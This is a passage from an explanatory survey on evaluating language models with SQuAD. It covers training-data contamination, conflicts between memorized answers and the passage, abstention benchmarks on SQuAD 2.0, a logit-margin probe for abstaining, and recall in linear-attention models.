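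The clearest evidence about the text of SQuAD questions comes from QNLI, a test that takes questions and sentences from SQuAD and asks whether the sentence answers the question. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched for exact copies of such test items, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, in C4, the web collection used to train T5. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the range of rates across GLUE, the collection of tests that includes QNLI, as under 2% to over 50%. The lowest rate was for QNLI's questions and the highest was for its sentences, so C4 contained much of the Wikipedia text but few of the questions. Exact matching misses reworded copies, and the result doesn't apply to newer training collections.

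*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) tested SQuAD for contamination. Meta's researchers looked for runs of eight tokens that a test item shared with the training text, and compared scores on items with more and less overlap. Many SQuAD items counted as contaminated at a low threshold, but the models did no better on them. The researchers suggest that contamination may not help on SQuAD, or that runs of eight tokens are too short to detect the contamination that does.

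Both explanations are plausible. A SQuAD prompt already includes the passage, so a model may gain little from having seen it in training. An overlap in the passage also doesn't show whether the training data included the question and its answer, which would help much more.

Removing every development question from the training data would not make all models comparable. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found in experiments with GPT-2 Large that training on similar data often helped as much as training on the test data. A model that was trained on SQuAD's 130,319 public training questions has an advantage over one that wasn't, even if neither has seen the development set.

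### When memory and the passage disagree

A model can also know the answer without having seen the question, because SQuAD asks about facts that appear on many websites. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, measured this with 10,507 SQuAD questions in three steps:

1. They asked each question without its passage and recorded the model's answer from memory.
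2. They set aside every question for which that answer was correct or compatible with the passage.
3. They asked the remaining questions again, this time with the passage.

A model asked which disease the inventor Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873 might answer "malaria" from memory. The answer in the passage is cholera, so the question goes on to the third step.

Answering from memory, Llama 2 7B contradicted the passage on 67% of the questions and the larger Mixtral 8x7B on 57%. The other 43% of Mixtral's answers were therefore right, or at least compatible with the passage. In Kaushik and Lipton's 2018 test, QANet had an F1 of only 4.0 without the passage. The test showed that older systems needed the passage, but this is no longer safe to assume for language models.

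The models seldom repeated a wrong answer once they had the passage. Llama 2 did so in 0.4% of the conflicts (about 28 questions) and Mixtral in 0.1% (about 6). Llama 2 switched to the right answer in 90.3% of cases and Mixtral in 88.9%, and they gave a new wrong answer in the rest. Across six datasets, a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if the words of that answer also appeared in the passage.

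These low rates don't show that the models would follow any passage. The experiment included only questions they had answered incorrectly from memory, and their confidence in those answers may not have been high. A harder test changes the passage so that it contradicts an answer the model gives correctly from memory. For example, if a passage about France names a capital other than Paris, a model that follows the passage should give that name.

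Kortukov and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues that made such changes and found that models kept their original answer in up to 75% of cases on NewsQA. The difference may be due to the altered passages, the older models or how strongly the models had memorized information.

*LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) lists a 2022 project that applied this idea to SQuAD and other datasets, using the language models T5 and PaLM. The project trained the models to follow the text by using passages with swapped names, and used SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions as examples in which the passage doesn't help. *DisentQA* (2022) instead trains a model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory.

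An ordinary SQuAD score can't show whether a generative model took its answers from the passage or from memory. To find out, a researcher needs to ask the questions without the passage as well, or change the answer in the passage and check whether the model's answer changes with it.

### Testing whether a model abstains

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include questions a model should decline to answer. SQuAD 2.0 is in the group where the supplied text lacks necessary information. The benchmark uses at most 3,500 questions from each dataset and measures *abstention recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

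A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each reply is an abstention. It counts "I don't know", a request for clarification or a correction of a false premise as abstentions, though SQuAD's script would give no points for any of these. Its verdicts agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The judge's prompt includes the dataset's own label for whether the tested model should abstain. This could influence the verdict, although the judge is told that the label may be wrong.

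The main finding concerns models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The table compares two of them with the models they were built from, averaged over all the datasets:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
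| s1.1 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The reasoning versions answered more questions correctly but abstained much less often. Their reasoning often contained doubts but ended in a definite answer. Instructions that described when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model, much as Slobodkin and colleagues' hint did. These results are averages over very different datasets, so they don't show how large the effect is on SQuAD 2.0. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

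*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) objects that unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and similar datasets have no matching answerable version, which is overstated for SQuAD. Crowdworkers often wrote SQuAD's unanswerable questions by editing an existing question, and researchers have matched 20,240 pairs. But only the question changes within each pair, so SQuAD 2.0 can test whether a model detects that a question doesn't fit the passage, but not whether the model would stop answering if someone deleted the one sentence it needed. The puzzles in *Load-Bearing Context* are closer to that second test.

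### A null score for generative models

A researcher who can read a model's logits can measure how close it came to abstaining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, collected the tokens with which models begin replies such as "I don't know", and compared their logits with those of all other tokens just before the model starts to write:

margin = highest logit of any other token − highest logit of an abstaining token

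If the best ordinary token has a logit of 12.0 and the best abstaining token has 9.5, the margin is 2.5 and the model tends to answer. If the margin is negative, the model tends to abstain. The margin resembles BERT's comparison between the best span's score and the null score, but it uses only the first token of the reply.

The group tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from SQuAD 2.0 and two other datasets. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model and dataset, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The lowest value, 0.64, was for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0. Yet the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

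To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from different parts of the network. Typically, about 5% of the parts had most of the influence. Those in earlier layers shifted the margin towards answering, and those in later layers shifted it back, often by too little. A small classifier using the activity of these parts decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. However, the classifier was trained on labelled questions, while the margin used a fixed cut-off of zero, so tuning the cut-off might have closed some of the gap.

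Slobodkin and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their models' alternative replies to unanswerable questions. Even when a model's most probable reply was an answer, a slightly less probable one was often that the question had no answer.

Studies of this kind need questions whose wording doesn't reveal whether they are answerable. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that on the SelfAware dataset, a simple classifier could predict answerability from a question's wording alone with an AUROC of 0.87. On such a dataset, a probe of a model's internal state may detect little more than the style of the question. SQuAD 2.0 is less vulnerable, since Asai and Choi's question-only classifier was right only 63% of the time. It is therefore a reasonable dataset for this research if researchers also test the probe on other kinds of questions.

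### Recall in models with a fixed-size memory

A transformer stores a record of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. *Linear attention* and other recurrent designs compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Long texts then take fewer resources to process, but details can get lost. Researchers use SQuAD to measure this loss, usually together with five other datasets. In this suite, the prompt ends with an unfinished statement that the answer completes.

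Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained five models of about 340 million parameters on the same 15 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in their attention method. In addition to the usual prompt, they tried one that repeated the four words just before the answer in the passage. For a passage with the words "Shortly after he arrived, Tesla contracted cholera", this prompt would be "he arrived, Tesla contracted". These are the accuracies on SQuAD:

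| Attention method | Usual prompt | Four words before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (softmax) | 28.4% | 74.0% |
| DeltaNet | 29.3% | 58.5% |
| Gated Linear Attention | 31.4% | 51.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 31.9% | 59.5% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 34.8% | 64.3% |

The standard transformer comes last with the usual prompt but leads by almost ten points or more with the four-word prompt. Models this small often fail to connect a question to the right part of the passage, which hides any difference in how well they can look something up. The four-word prompt removes that difficulty, but SQuAD then no longer tests whether a model understands questions.

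To check that the models used the passage, Lindqvist and Orvieto removed it or replaced the answer in it with unrelated words for the other five datasets, but not for SQuAD. With the four-word prompt and no passage, the models answered correctly at most 7.2% of the time.

The weakness comes partly from training. When Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences within the training texts during the last fifth of training, Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy with the four-word prompt rose from 64.3% to 75.9%. The standard transformer also improved, to 81.3%.

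The fixed size of the state also matters. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a model combining recurrent layers with standard attention, includes an artificial task in which models had to retrieve one of 128 stored bits. A recurrent model trained on this task was right only 68% of the time, where chance is 50%, while a transformer was nearly perfect.

*Switching Linear Attention* (2026) compares its new design with earlier ones on the same six datasets as Lindqvist and Orvieto, and standard attention again scored highest. SQuAD is useful for such comparisons as long as the models share their training data and the prompt stays fixed. However, it is a mild test, because Lindqvist and Orvieto found the largest deficit in ordinary web text when the model had to recall something from at least 512 tokens earlier, and most SQuAD passages are much shorter than that.
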